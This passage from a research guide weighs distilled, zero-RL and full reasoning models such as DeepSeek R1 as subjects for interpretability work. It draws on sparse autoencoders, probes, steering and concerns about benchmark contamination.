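Explicit advice on this choice is rare and inconsistent. *大模型机制可解释性tutorial*, a Chinese tutorial on interpretability, quotes the application guide for MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. Like DeepSeek, the guide points researchers to distilled models. It calls small ones such as the 1.5B student "quite tractable to study", but adds that larger ones will be better.

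Goodfire chose the full R1 instead. It described its SAEs as the first public ones trained on "a true reasoning model", which seems to exclude models distilled from R1. Ettinger and colleagues care more about knowing the training data. They point out that if an open model's pretraining data included the test problems, even meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as real ones. By that standard, all the Qwen-based models in the table of families are suspect, whether distilled or trained with RL.

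The argument that distilled models are more practical to study has weakened since early 2025, because small zero-RL models now cost about the same to run. A researcher with one 80-gigabyte processor can study a distilled model and a zero-RL sibling side by side, and it makes sense to do so from the start. But if the zero-RL model's activations barely differ from its base model's, as in Tsatsos's preliminary run, a probe that works on both the distilled and zero-RL models provides little evidence about RL. Measuring that difference first takes very little computation.

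A mid-sized mixed model is usually the better choice for claims about finished reasoning models. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B solved 80.6% of AIME 2024 problems, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 70.3%, and Olmo takes up no more memory.

Researchers can study a large model directly, though it is difficult. Goodfire trained SAEs on R1, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes trained on R1 and GPT-OSS. Goodfire also published the passages that most strongly activate each of its R1 features, so researchers without the hardware to run R1 can check whether it has a feature resembling one they found in a student. They would still need to run R1 to test what that feature does.

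Large-model findings can also suggest experiments on small ones. Goodfire suspects that R1 treats its opening phrase almost as part of the prompt because more than 95% of its English reasoning begins with "Okay,". R1's students learned from similar text, so steering them from the first token may fail, as it does in R1. A zero-RL model that rarely opens this way shouldn't have this problem. If it does, Goodfire's explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.
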